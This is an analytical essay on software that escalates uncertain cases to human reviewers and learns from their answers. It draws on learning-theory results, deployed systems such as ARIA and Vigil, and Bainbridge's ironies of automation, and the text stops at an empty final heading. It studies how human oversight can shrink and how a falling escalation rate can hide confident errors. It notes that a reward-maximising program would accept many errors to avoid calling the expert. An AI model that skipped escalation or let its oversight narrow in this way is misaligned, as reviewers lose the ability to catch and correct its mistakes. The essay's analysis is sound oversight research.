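# Does Learning from Escalated Cases Shrink What Human Overseers See?

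## How a system learns from the cases it passes to people

Many organisations let software decide their routine cases and have people decide the rest. A payment company's software compares new customers with watchlists, a chatbot answers questions about bills, and a social network's classifier removes posts. Each passes some cases to a human reviewer because its confidence is low. Escalation means passing a case to a person instead of deciding it, and a cleared case is one the system decides without a person seeing it. In a growing number of these systems, the software also learns from the reviewer's answers and can then clear similar cases alone. The answers people give while overseeing the system therefore keep changing which cases they see. The worry is that they will see fewer and less typical cases, and that reviewers who see nothing else will get worse at the work.

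### One case through the loop

He, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a loop of this kind in *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time*. Their system, ARIA, screens names for the payment service TikTok Pay. It compares a user's details with an entry on a watchlist to determine whether the two are the same person. A language model writes a provisional answer with its reasons, then responds to a fixed list of questions about that answer, such as whether it rests on an assumption or lacks a relevant rule. Based on its responses, the model rates its confidence as high, moderate or low. If confidence is high, the system decides the case itself. Otherwise, it sends a question to a compliance expert, unless it has used up a preset budget of questions. A system's escalation threshold is the level of confidence below which it escalates.

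The expert may reply with a verdict, an explanation or a rule. ARIA stores the reply with a date, compares it with older entries and marks any that the new reply overrides. When a later case arrives, ARIA retrieves and uses the stored entries that are still valid, recent and similar to the case. It may now have high confidence on a case where it would have had moderate confidence a month earlier, and it then doesn't pass the case to a person.

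He and colleagues ran ARIA over 11,846 real cases in date order, of which 156 were true matches. It caught 80 per cent of the matches with a budget of 50 questions and 89 per cent with a budget of 1,000. With no limit, it asked 3,121 questions and caught 94 per cent. The answers therefore improve the decisions, but the comparison varies how much the system may ask and does not track whether it asks less often as it learns. The loop also changes the work that still reaches people. An expert took about twelve minutes to review a case from scratch, and He and colleagues note that answering a question from ARIA, which comes with the model's reflections, is much faster. Answering a question also gives the expert less practice than a full review.

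When the system is confident and wrong, it gets no correction, because it learns the right answer only for the cases it escalates. This is called one-sided feedback. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2025) models it mathematically. For each query, the software either pays for an expert's answer or guesses, and after a guess it doesn't find out the right answer. An organisation can get round this with an audit sample, in which a person works through randomly chosen cleared cases as if the system had escalated them.

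Their most cautious algorithm also shows which cases remain for the expert. It treats each query as a point in space, with queries of similar meaning placed close together. For each answer the expert has given, the algorithm draws the smallest shape without dents, called the convex hull, around all the points that received that answer. A new point inside a hull gets that hull's answer. A point outside every hull goes to the expert, and the hull for the expert's answer expands to include it. If the true regions also have no dents, the algorithm never gives a wrong answer. Because the hulls can only grow, the expert's cases increasingly lie in the gaps between them and along their edges. Under the model's assumptions, the number of times the algorithm asks the expert grows far more slowly than the number of queries. Réveillard and colleagues contrast this with "learning to defer", an older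 line of research in which software learns when to hand over to a person from a finished dataset, before it is put to use.

### What becomes of the answer

The simplest thing to do with an answer is to store it in a knowledge base. Vigil, a support assistant on ByteDance's cloud platform, works inside conversations that a human analyst has already joined, and turns the analyst's solutions into entries it can reuse. *Help Without Being Asked* (Liu, He and Zhang, 2026) describes a host machine failure in June 2025. Vigil had no answer for the first customer, and engineers worked out a stopgap, moving the service by hand to a reserved machine. Later that day a second customer reported the same fault, and Vigil supplied the stopgap before an analyst stepped in. Between March 2025 and January 2026 the system collected 272,325 entries from 131,433 support sessions. Its check on them is weak, because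 it counts one of Vigil's answers as correct if the conversation moves on and nobody returns to the topic, although only 59 per cent of the deployed model's answers were correct in Liu and colleagues' own test. A later conversation can still overturn the entry.

Tencent Cloud's SkillEvo rewrites the instructions a support agent works from. In *SkillEvo*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 2,000 tickets that had all gone to a person. They used the earlier three quarters to find and fill gaps in the instructions and kept the latest quarter as a test. Over four rounds of revision, the share of test tickets solved rose from 30.0 to 81.8 per cent. These tests used simulated customers, each reconstructed from a real ticket, rather than live service. A person confirms each revision before it goes into use. Even with the unrevised instructions, the agent solved nearly a third of the test tickets,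 although all of them had originally gone to a person. Perhaps the simulated customers were easier to satisfy than the real ones, or perhaps some tickets were never hard, since roughly 40 per cent of the tickets went to a person at the very start of the conversation.

An expert's answer can also become a rule, a practice older than language models. In ripple-down rules, an expert who finds a wrong conclusion adds a rule for that case, and the method rejects any rule that would change the conclusion for earlier stored cases. In *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, Compton, Preston and colleagues added a warning for unfamiliar cases. The system records the range of values seen on each path through the rules and flags any case with a value outside that range. For example, it flags a laboratory result higher than any before it. Once the expert accepts the system's conclusion,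 the range widens, and the next result that high passes without a warning. In an early trial on a medical system of 600 rules, the system flagged every error, and the expert had to check only about 40 per cent of cases. In larger simulations, the warnings caught many errors but missed others.

Fine-tuning trains the model itself further on a large batch of collected answers. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), a new classifier may start with low confidence about whether posts break the rules. Reviewers make the final decision, and the classifier becomes more accurate after thousands of these decisions. At Airbnb, 40 support workers compared replies suggested by a model, recorded which ones they used and flagged missing knowledge. In *Agent-in-the-Loop*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used these notes to retrain the company's models and cut the time between updates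 from three months to weeks. The workers annotated cases they were already handling, whether or not a system had escalated them. Learning from people therefore need not narrow what they see, but it starts to when the answers come only from escalated cases and prevent similar cases from being escalated.

Finally, an operator can recalibrate the threshold. The operator can use the reviewers' answers to check how often the system's provisional judgments were right at each level of confidence, and let the system decide where they were nearly always right. Réveillard and colleagues' practical algorithm has a similar setting that controls how readily it guesses. Lowering the threshold reduces escalations immediately, even if the system has learned nothing, so a fall in escalations is poor evidence of learning unless the threshold stayed the same.

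A fixed rule for exceptions has no such loop. If an insurer sends every claim above a certain sum to a person, the person's decisions don't change the rule, and large claims keep arriving as before. Management by exception is the old form of this. In *Shop Management*, Taylor (1911) wanted managers to stop initialling every letter and instead read condensed reports with the exceptions marked. He wanted these reports to cover every element of the business and to mark the especially good exceptions as well as the especially bad. A reviewer who gets only the cases that fall below an escalation threshold, by contrast, has no such summary.

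### An office with 100,000 claims a month

An insurance office might receive 100,000 claims a month, of which its system escalates 1,000 and clears the other 99,000. The escalation rate, which is the share of all cases in a period that are escalated, is then 1 per cent. The case mix is the proportions of ordinary, difficult and faulty cases among those a reviewer sees. If the escalated claims include 600 ordinary, 300 difficult and 100 faulty ones, the mix is 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Prevalence is the share of cases in a given set that contain the problem being looked for, so the prevalence of faulty claims among the escalated ones is 10 per cent. Among the cleared claims it might be 0.1 per cent, or 99 claims, but the office cannot know this without an audit sample.

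These invented figures show what happens if the system then learns until the escalation rate halves, and learns to handle ordinary claims faster than the others. The last row also assumes that business grows tenfold.

| | Claims a month | Escalation rate | Escalated | Ordinary | Difficult | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100,000 | 1.0% | 1,000 | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| Rate halves, same volume | 100,000 | 0.5% | 500 | 150 | 270 | 80 |
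| Rate halves, volume grows tenfold | 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 5,000 | 1,500 | 2,700 | 800 |

In the last row, reviewers see 0.5 per cent of all claims, down from 1 per cent, but the number they see has risen from 1,000 to 5,000 a month. Ordinary claims make up 30 per cent of those they see, down from 60 per cent, though the number has increased from 600 to 1,500. How many ordinary claims each reviewer sees depends on staffing. At the start, five reviewers had 200 claims each, 120 of them ordinary. If the office hires enough people to keep each reviewer at 200 claims, it needs 25 reviewers, and each sees 60 ordinary claims a month. The number of claims that nobody sees has grown from 99,000 to 995,000.

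The mix of cases can also change for reasons that have little to do with learning. Meta (2024) reports that its reviewers once spent most of their time on posts that users had reported, many of them mild or harmless, and now concentrate on "severe, viral, nuanced, novel and complex content". The company credits better technology, which it trains on every reviewer decision. But it also ranks posts for review by severity, speed of spread and likelihood of a violation, and that ranking would change the mix even if the classifiers learned nothing. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes an extension of this division of labour, in which advanced AI systems take over more enforcement as they pass the company's tests and people keep decisions such as the final appeal over a disabled account.

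### Bainbridge's irony

The fear that this arrangement makes reviewers less skilled comes from work on industrial automation. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) considered operators in process plants and, occasionally, pilots. A designer who thinks the operator is unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator now monitors a process they used to control. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Yet the operator has to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the job demands more skill than usual.

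Bainbridge also argued that knowledge depends on practice, because people quickly recall what they use often and learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing what happens. Operators need a sense of its current state too. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone called in suddenly by an alarm does not have that time. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have.

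Bainbridge reasoned from studies of skill, memory and attention, and did not measure a decline over years of automated work. Only part of the argument applies to a claims office, because a reviewer can usually take time over a file, while a plant operator may have minutes or seconds. Reviewers still depend on practice and on a feel for what normal cases look like. The tasks left to people in Bainbridge's plants stayed the same until an engineer redesigned the system, but with the learning loop, each answer a reviewer gives can remove a task.

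He and colleagues warn that their own system could cause compliance staff to lose skill as they deal directly with fewer complex decisions. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, makes the stronger claim that the better the system, the less practice its overseers get and the weaker their oversight becomes. Bainbridge was more careful. She wrote that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience on the job, while the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone, may require the most operator training. On that view, the number of cases each person handles matters, and a fall in the percentage of cases passed to people is little evidence by itself that they are losing practice.

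### Three claims and what would count against them

The worry runs together three claims, any of which could be true without the others.

One prediction is that people will see a smaller share of cases as the system learns. It would be evidence against this if the escalation rate held steady or rose while the system kept learning under an unchanged threshold. That could easily happen if new products and new kinds of fraud brought in unfamiliar claims as fast as the system learned to handle the old ones.

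Another point to check is whether the cases left to people are untypical. The office would compare its escalated claims with a random sample of all claims, including those in the audit sample. If the two had much the same mix of cases, this would be false. Systems also escalate cases for reasons other than difficulty, such as a customer insisting on a person or a regulation requiring a signature, and these cases make the escalated mix more typical.

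The claim that reviewers get worse is the hardest to test, because harder cases produce more mistakes even when a reviewer's ability hasn't changed. A fair test gives the same cases to reviewers with different recent experience, or to the same reviewers before and after the change. Even then, a drop in performance can have several causes. Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice or reliance on a system. A criterion shift is a change in how much evidence a reviewer wants before calling something a problem. A change in how common problems are can cause this shift without affecting the reviewer's ability to recognize them. Alarm fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alarms after many that needed no action, and habituation is declining attention to a repeated request, such as a request for approval. A reviewer with either of these may still have the skills to do the work.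 The claim would fail if reviewers who saw only escalated cases judged a common set of test cases as well as colleagues who saw the full range. They might even do better, since reviewers could learn more from 200 difficult cases than from 200 easy ones.

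## What learning theory predicts about how often the expert is asked

Mathematics can partly answer two of these questions: whether people will see a smaller share of cases, and whether those cases will be untypical. Since the 1990s, a branch of learning theory called selective sampling, or label-efficient prediction, has studied programs that predict the right answer (the "label") for each case in a stream and can request it. *Toward a General Theory of Online Selective Sampling* (Hanneke and Yang, 2021) studies the basic trade-off between the number of mistakes such a program makes and the number of labels it requests. Researchers in this field try to limit requests, and their calculations also show how often the system will ask the person who supplies the labels, and about which cases.

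### A rule that never guesses wrong

Réveillard and colleagues give their program one of three payoffs for each case. A correct guess earns β, which is zero or more; a call to the expert, which is an escalation, earns α, which is zero or less; and a wrong guess earns γ, which is no higher than α and usually much lower. Their experiments set these payoffs to +1, −1 and −10. Ignoring what the program learns from the expert's answer, guessing then has a higher expected payoff than calling whenever the chance of error is below 2 in 11, or about 18 per cent. A program that simply maximised its reward would therefore make many errors to avoid calling the expert. Success is measured by regret, the gap between what the program earns over T cases and what it would have earned by guessing every case correctly.

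Their cautious algorithm guesses only when a new case lies inside the convex hull of earlier cases that share a label. It never guesses wrong if the expert is always right and each label's true region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. The region then contains the whole hull, and since the regions don't overlap, a new case inside the hull must have that label. The algorithm's regret therefore comes only from calls to the expert and equals (β − α) times the expected number of calls.

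In one dimension each case is a single number, and each label covers an interval. The hull for a label is the stretch between the lowest and highest cases the expert has given that label. For N labels and T cases, Réveillard and colleagues prove that the expected number of calls is at most 2N ln(T + 1). With 50 labels and a million cases, the bound is about 1,400 calls, or 0.14 per cent of cases. The result holds for any distribution of cases in which no single value has positive probability.

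They also prove that when the cases are evenly distributed and the labels are placed as unfavorably as possible, every algorithm's loss from calls and errors is at least a fixed multiple of (N − 1) log T. This lower bound grows at the same rate as the upper bound, but with two labels the upper bound is several hundred times larger. The theory therefore shows that the loss grows logarithmically but does not closely determine the number of calls. The expert also never becomes entirely unnecessary, because the logarithm keeps rising, however slowly.

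### Two labels on a line

The number can be worked out for a simple example. Suppose the insurance office gives each claim a score, and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The right decision is to pay claims below 0.5 and refuse those above it, but the system doesn't know the border at the start. It sends a claim to the expert unless the score lies between those of two earlier claims that had the same right answer as each other.

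The newest of n claims has a 1/n chance of being the highest so far and the same chance of being the lowest. By claim number t, each answer has applied to about t/2 claims, so the chance that claim t sets a new record for its answer is about 4/t. Adding these chances gives 4H(T), where H(T) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/T. This total is about 4.8 too high because 4/t is too large for the first few claims, giving 4 for the very first when the system can call the expert only once. So the expected number of calls is about 4H(T) − 4.8, which agrees with the exact formula of Réveillard and colleagues once the first call is included. That gives about 25 calls in the first 1,000 claims, 9 in the next 9,000 and 9 in the next 90,000, so the escalation rate falls from 2.5 per cent to 0.1 per cent and then to 0.01 per cent.

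By claim 10,000, only claims that fall in four narrow gaps can still lead to a call to the expert. One gap lies on each side of the border and one at each end of the scale, and each is about one ten-thousandth of the scale wide. The system clears all other claims, so the expert no longer sees any that score 0.3, for example. The late calls are a mixture of the hardest claims, which score close to 0.5, and very easy ones at the extremes, such as a claim that scores 0.0001 and should clearly be paid.

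A slightly more sophisticated system would not ask about the extremes. Réveillard and colleagues point out that a system can sometimes deduce the label of a case outside every hull. Suppose the office has paid some claims and refused others with higher scores. A claim that scores lower than all the paid ones can't be one to refuse, because the hull of refused claims would then stretch across the paid ones. With this reasoning, the system would make about half as many late calls, or four or five for each tenfold increase in claims, all of them at the border.

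The narrowing also occurs without hulls. An older algorithm, published by Cohn and colleagues in 1994, keeps every rule that fits the answers so far and asks the expert only when those rules give different answers for the new case. Réveillard and colleagues describe their method as a faster approximation of it, and report that the older one is known to make the fewest requests among methods that never err. Any system built on this principle stops asking about ordinary cases first, because earlier answers settle those soonest. An Alignment Forum post on *reliable prediction* raises the related problem that a system that asks people about the most ambiguous questions may ask "weird" ones that teach it little. One remedy it mentions is to draw questions from a realistic model of those that come up.

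### Where calls fall more slowly

Describing a real case usually takes more than one number. In d dimensions, Réveillard and colleagues show that the cautious algorithm's calls to the expert grow as (log T)^d, provided the regions have flat sides and no part of the space is too crowded or too empty. Random cases soon fill the middle of a region but take far longer to cover its corners and edges. For two labels that divide a square into equal rectangles, the main term of their formula is about 2.7(log T)². Ignoring smaller terms, that is about 130 calls in the first 1,000 cases and 350 in the first 100,000. The calls grow at the same rate even if most cases resemble one another, as long as the distribution is smooth and leaves no part of the space empty, because they come from the thinly covered edges.

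In high dimensions, the formula has little practical meaning until the number of cases is exponential in d. With fewer cases, the hulls fill almost none of the space, and nearly every case falls outside them. In the experiments, text embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a query's meaning, had between 784 and 4,096 dimensions. A support desk that used the cautious rule on them would keep sending almost every query to its staff.

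The practical variant guesses a label if the case's distance to that label's hull is at most τ times its distance to any other hull, where τ is a setting between 0 and 1. At τ = 0 it is the same as the cautious rule, and at τ = 1 the system stops asking once every label has appeared. Réveillard and colleagues tested it on synthetic data with five labels and 5,000 cases, placed either evenly across the space or in clusters around a typical case for each label. The table gives average results, excluding the calls made before every label had appeared.

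| Dimensions | Placement of cases | τ = 0 | τ = 0.4 | τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Even | 59 calls, no errors | 29 calls, 3 errors | 20 calls, 34 errors |
| 4 | Even | 1,476 calls, no errors | 722 calls, 12 errors | 291 calls, 191 errors |
| 10 | Even | 4,725 calls, no errors | 3,762 calls, 1 error | 1,517 calls, 196 errors |
| 50 | Even | 4,981 calls, no errors | 4,981 calls, no errors | 4,976 calls, no errors |
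| 10 | Clustered | 4,400 calls, no errors | 132 calls, no errors | 3 calls, no errors |
| 50 | Clustered | 4,989 calls, no errors | 7 calls, no errors | No calls, no errors |

The looser rule does much better when cases are clustered. With evenly placed cases in ten dimensions, it avoids about two-thirds of the calls to the expert and makes 196 errors. With clustered cases, it avoids nearly all calls and makes no errors. A business whose customers mostly ask the same few questions is closer to the clustered case, so its escalation rate could fall very fast. Réveillard and colleagues have no proof of how the looser rule behaves in general. The expert doesn't correct the rule's guesses, so the cases from which it builds its hulls are no longer a fair sample, and its errors stay among the cleared cases.

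They also analyse a method that produces a quite different case mix. It sends every case to the expert until it has a good estimate of the typical case for each label, and then it never asks again. While it is asking, the expert sees ordinary cases in their ordinary proportions. If the clusters are equally common and well separated, the total number of calls is proportional to N log N for any run length up to a limit exponential in d.

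All these results assume that each case comes independently from the same distribution. An adversary who chooses the cases can remove the savings entirely. When cases lie on a line and have one of two labels, the adversary always picks the midpoint of the stretch where the border between the labels might still lie. Even if the expert has answered every earlier case, the system must either ask again or be wrong half the time. The combined number of calls and errors therefore grows in proportion to the number of cases. Ordinary customers don't choose their claims this way, but a fraudster looking for the largest sum that passes without question does something similar.

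Noise in the answers also slows the decline. Huang, Salgia and Zhao (2019), in *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings*, study a stream in which the right answer is partly random, especially near the border. Their bound on the number of requests grows as T to the power (2 − 2a)/(2 − a), times a squared logarithm, where a is between 0 and 1 and is higher when the noise falls off quickly away from the border. At a = 1 only the squared logarithm remains. At a = 0.5 the power is two-thirds, which for 100,000 cases gives about 2,150 before the other factors. Reviewers often disagree about borderline cases, so a real office probably resembles the noisy model more than the noiseless one.

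Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023), in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, make no assumption about where the cases come from. Their "experts" are forecasting rules, not people. The program weights each rule by its record and decides at random whether to ask for the true answer, with a probability that depends on how far the rules disagree. If a share x of the weight favours one of two answers, the probability is close to 4x(1 − x). It is 1 when the weight is evenly split, 0.36 at 90 to 10 and 0.04 at 99 to 1. In the worst case, achieving the best possible regret requires a number of answers proportional to the number of rounds. When one rule beats all the others by a steady margin, the number grows roughly as the square root of the rounds, so a million rounds might need about a thousand answers, multiplied by a factor that depends on the margin. The share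 of rounds in which the program asks then still tends to zero, though much more slowly than in the example on the line. A simple version of the formula also adds a small constant to the probability, so the program occasionally asks about a case on which every rule agrees.

People can be asked fewer questions during a program's training without handling fewer cases afterwards. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) trains a program to send each case to the most suitable of several experts, which may be people or other models. In the favourable case, the number of times the program must consult an expert during training grows as the square root of the number of examples, or even logarithmically. Once trained, the program still sends each expert every case that the expert handles best, so the expert's share of the work can stay the same as long as the set of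 experts and the kinds of case do.

### New kinds of case set a floor

The claims on the line are also convenient because no new kind ever appears. Suppose instead that 0.5 per cent of claims are of kinds the office has never handled, and that each differs so much from the others that earlier answers don't help. The system sends all of these to the expert, in addition to the familiar claims it asks about.

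| Claims | Calls with no new kinds | Escalation rate | Calls with 0.5% new kinds | Escalation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 25 | 2.5% | 30 | 3.0% |
| Next 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% | 54 | 0.6% |
| Next 90,000 | 9 | 0.01% | 459 | 0.51% |

The escalation rate stops falling at about 0.5 per cent, however well the system learns. About 450 of the 459 calls in the last row concern new kinds of claim. The number of calls also rises in proportion to the number of claims, because twice as many claims include twice as many of a new kind. The bound of 2N log(T + 1) behaves similarly. It is proportional to the number of labels, so if new labels appear in proportion to the cases, the bound grows at least as fast.

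This example assumes that no new kind of claim recurs. If a new fraud turned up a thousand times, the expert might have to judge only the first few instances, and the floor would then depend on how often new frauds begin rather than on how common each becomes. Change can also be milder, with familiar claims becoming more or less common. Yang's *Active Learning with a Drifting Distribution* proves bounds on both mistakes and label requests when the distribution of cases changes over time. The pace of such change may matter more than the quality of the learning algorithm to an office that wants to predict its own escalation rate.

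### When one mistake can't be undone

A system's average performance can look good even if it causes a disaster. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider a system that can make irreparable mistakes, such as a surgical robot. At each step, the system receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff for an action is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The system's score is the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of getting through all T steps safely. Its regret is the mentor's score minus its own. The system never observes the payoffs, so it can learn only from the mentor.

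They want the system to become self-sufficient, meaning that the expected number of questions grows more slowly than T, so the share of steps on which the system asks tends to zero as T increases. To let the system learn from one case about another, they assume what they call local generalisation. If the system copies what the mentor did on an earlier input, the payoff differs from that of the action the mentor would take on the current input by at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs.

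In their first theorem, they prove that this isn't enough. In the worst case, the regret of any system that becomes self-sufficient tends to 1, meaning it almost certainly causes a catastrophe the mentor would have avoided. To prove this, they divide the inputs into many small sections and choose the safe action for each independently, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. Each wrong action is only slightly dangerous, but the risk accumulates over many inputs.

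The danger adds up with each wrong action. In an invented example with a million steps, 10,000 equal sections, two possible actions and L = 1, a wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. If the system asks 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and it guesses wrongly in about half of them. It then takes the wrong action around 450,000 times and has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of surviving them all, whereas the mentor would certainly have survived.

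The second theorem is positive, but it limits how complicated the mentor's behaviour can be. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and query rate both tend to zero, provided the system knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and one of two conditions holds. In the first, the class has a finite VC dimension, which means there is a limit to how many inputs it can label in every possible combination. The inputs also must not be concentrated too heavily in any small part of the space. In the second, the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter requirement, but the result then holds even if an adversary chooses the inputs one by one.

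The algorithm asks the mentor for help when an input is too far from every earlier input on which the mentor took the action the algorithm is about to take. It also asks at random, with a fixed probability at every step, whether or not the input is familiar. For one-dimensional inputs, that probability is T to the power −1/6, where T is the number of steps in the run. This is about 32 per cent for 1,000 steps and 10 per cent for a million. With ten dimensions, it is still above 70 per cent at a million steps. The query rate tends to zero as runs get longer, but so slowly that a hospital or a carmaker would hardly notice. The algorithm sets the probability of a random question at the start, based on the planned length, so it does not fall during a run. Self-sufficiency here means that longer runs need proportionally less help.

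The random questions also change which cases the mentor sees. Questions about unfamiliar inputs accumulate more slowly than random ones, so in a long enough run most questions concern inputs drawn in their natural proportions. This system's mentor would therefore see a shrinking but fairly typical share of the cases.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to systems whose actions change the situations they later face. For example, a robot that breaks its arm can't go back and try again. They show that such a system can still come close to the mentor's average reward per step while the share of steps on which it asks for help tends to zero. They compare the system with a mentor who starts from the same place and follows their own path, so a system that causes a crash isn't judged only on how well it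 does afterwards.

### The expert who never changes

All these guarantees assume that the expert's answers stay equally good however rarely the system asks. Réveillard and colleagues fix the true regions in advance, and their expert always reports them correctly. DeSalvo and colleagues choose from experts defined beforehand. Plaut and colleagues allow a mentor who makes mistakes, but the mentor's policy is fixed and a question only reveals part of it. The assumption is reasonable for a reference laboratory or another computer program, but if the expert is a person whose skill depends on practice, that practice tends to zero along with the query rate.

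In the example with claims on a line, at 1,000 claims a day, the expert gets about 25 calls on the first day. After the fourth day the expected number drops below one a day, and between the eleventh day and the hundredth there are only nine calls in all. An expert who needed one claim a day to stay in practice would be getting too few within a week. In the version with new kinds of claim, the expert still gets about five calls a day. That floor disappoints the office's manager but keeps the expert busy, although the expert gets practice on new kinds of claim and hardly any on ordinary ones.

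How much harm a less skilled expert does depends on where the mistake falls. Suppose the expert wrongly refuses a claim that scores 0.49995. The hull for refusals then stretches slightly over the border, and the system will wrongly refuse about one later claim in 20,000. Wrongly refusing a claim that scores 0.0001 stretches the same hull across nearly every claim that should be paid. A tired or rusty expert is much less likely to make the second mistake, because the claim is so clear. On familiar claims, the system also still has the answers the expert gave while in full practice. New kinds of claim are more worrying because they are hard to judge, the system has no earlier answer to compare, and it may apply the expert's answer to every similar claim that follows.

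A change in the mentor also changes what Plaut and colleagues' theorems would guarantee. If regret is measured against the mentor's current performance, a mentor who gets worse lowers the standard, and regret can vanish while both the system and the mentor become more dangerous. If it is measured against the mentor's original performance, the proof no longer applies, because the system is learning from answers the original mentor would not have given. Plaut and colleagues recommend that any high-stakes application have a mentor who is almost always safe. If mentors need practice to keep their skill, an organisation can't ensure this only at launch and then let the questions dwindle.

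The model of Réveillard and colleagues treats each call to the expert purely as a penalty, so a system that is certain of the answer has no reason to make one. If each call also helps to keep the expert competent for later cases, some calls are worth making even when the system would have guessed correctly, and the best query rate need not tend to zero. A model in which human skill changes with practice has to include the value of those calls, and estimating it requires evidence of how quickly people lose skill and which cases preserve it.

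## Why a falling escalation rate can hide errors

With one-sided feedback, nobody corrects the system's confident mistakes, so a false belief can lower the escalation rate just as real learning would. Suppose the insurance office's system becomes confident that it should pay claims for storm damage, even when there was no storm that week. It then clears these claims instead of escalating them, and customers who receive money they weren't owed seldom complain.

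### How a confident mistake survives

A lucky start is enough to cause this. Suppose the system stops asking about a kind of claim once its first five provisional answers have all been right. If its true accuracy is 80 per cent, it passes that test about one time in three (0.8⁵ = 0.33). It then gets one such claim in five wrong and receives no corrections. An unlucky start does less harm, because a system whose estimate of its accuracy is too low keeps asking, and the answers raise that estimate.

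Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, measured the effect with small language models answering mathematical and medical questions. Their system measured its confidence by how many of 20 attempts at a question gave the same answer, and learned from experts how often each level of agreement was right. One version estimated this accuracy using the plain average of its results so far. Over 100 runs of 100,000 questions, this version did worse in the runs where it asked experts less often, with a correlation between −0.85 and −0.95 in all nine pairings of model and question set. In one pairing, the share of questions passed to experts ranged from 15 to 31 per cent, and the extra loss compared with the best possible policy ranged from 11 to 10,658, where one wrong answer counts as 1. A manager who ranked those runs from lowest to highest escalation rate would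 have put some of the worst at the top.

Their remedy is to act on a pessimistic estimate, roughly the lowest accuracy that still fits the evidence, so the system keeps escalating cases until it has a long record. This protects against lucky starts, but it gives less protection if the cases change later, because their model assumes that accuracy at each confidence level stays constant.

Researchers call this general difficulty the selective labels problem, which Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the usual example. A court learns whether a defendant would miss their trial only if a judge releases them, so its records can't show what the jailed defendants would have done. Medicine has an older version, verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under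 Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. If doctors choose which patients get the definitive test based on who looks ill, the results bias estimates of how accurate the doctors' first assessment was.

Lakkaraju and colleagues partly solve this problem by using differences between judges. A lenient judge releases more people, so the court knows the outcomes for more of that judge's defendants. Researchers can test how a stricter rule would have done on the same people. An office could do something similar by applying a strict threshold to a random tenth of its claims, which would show what a looser threshold lets through. It would still learn nothing about claims that score above the strict threshold, including mistakes made with high confidence.

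Learning theory calls this kind of one-sided feedback "apple tasting". *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) studies a program that accepts or rejects each item and gets feedback only when it accepts, much as a taster has to bite an apple to find out whether it is bad. In the claims office, feedback comes only from escalated cases. With full feedback, and a true rule simple enough to learn, the program makes no more than a fixed number of mistakes however long it runs. With apple-tasting feedback, the number can keep growing. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves a limit that rises roughly with the square root of the number of items, and shows that for some problems no deterministic program can do better. A program that never accepts an item it expects to be bad can make far more mistakes.

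### Four reasons for the same fall

Suppose the office's escalation rate falls from 1 per cent in January to 0.5 per cent in June. The system may have learned, someone may have loosened the threshold, or June's claims may be easier. The claims may also have changed in a way the confidence score doesn't detect, as when a repair firm starts sending inflated bills that look ordinary. If the office has kept January's version of the system, it can separate these causes with two replays and an audit sample.

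| Cause of the fall | June's version on January's claims, at January's threshold | January's version on June's claims, at January's threshold | Error rate among cleared claims, from audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real learning | About 0.5% escalated | About 1% escalated | Same or lower |
| Looser threshold | About 1% | About 1% | Usually higher, mostly just above the new threshold |
| Easier claims | About 1% | About 0.5% | Same or lower |
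| Drift the score misses | About 1% | About 0.5% | Higher |

The replays can't separate easier claims from unnoticed drift, because in both cases the old version is confident about the new claims. Only people who work through some of the cleared claims can tell the two apart. They are also needed to tell whether a system has learned something false, because its replays look like those of real learning and only its errors differ.

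Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) make a similar separation in *CARE* for a customer-service model at Keeta, the food-delivery arm of the Chinese company Meituan. Because live traffic keeps shifting, they use its rate of bad conversations only for monitoring, and they compare versions of the model on a fixed set of cases. Such a set needs to include cleared cases with known answers, because a set built from old escalations would test the new version only on cases that the old version had already flagged as uncertain.

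A threshold can also loosen without anyone intending it. In the model of Saketos and colleagues, the best policy accepts less reliable answers as the experts' queue grows and escalates nothing when the queue is full, so a busy month can lower the escalation rate. In another test, they raised the penalty for a review from zero to half the penalty for a wrong answer. The share of questions passed to experts fell from 49 to 19 per cent, and the share answered correctly fell from 90 to 80 per cent.

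The escalation rate can also fall because reviewers have got worse. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for when a review is worth its cost: q < 1 − r − c/L, where q is the chance that the system is right, r the chance that an error remains after review, c the cost of a review and L the loss from an error. If a review costs £10, an error costs £1,000 and reviewers leave an error 2 per cent of the time, the office should escalate any claim on which the system is less than 97 per cent likely to be right. If r rises to 10 per cent, the cut-off drops to 89 per cent, so an office that followed the rule would escalate fewer claims.

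### What a clean audit can establish

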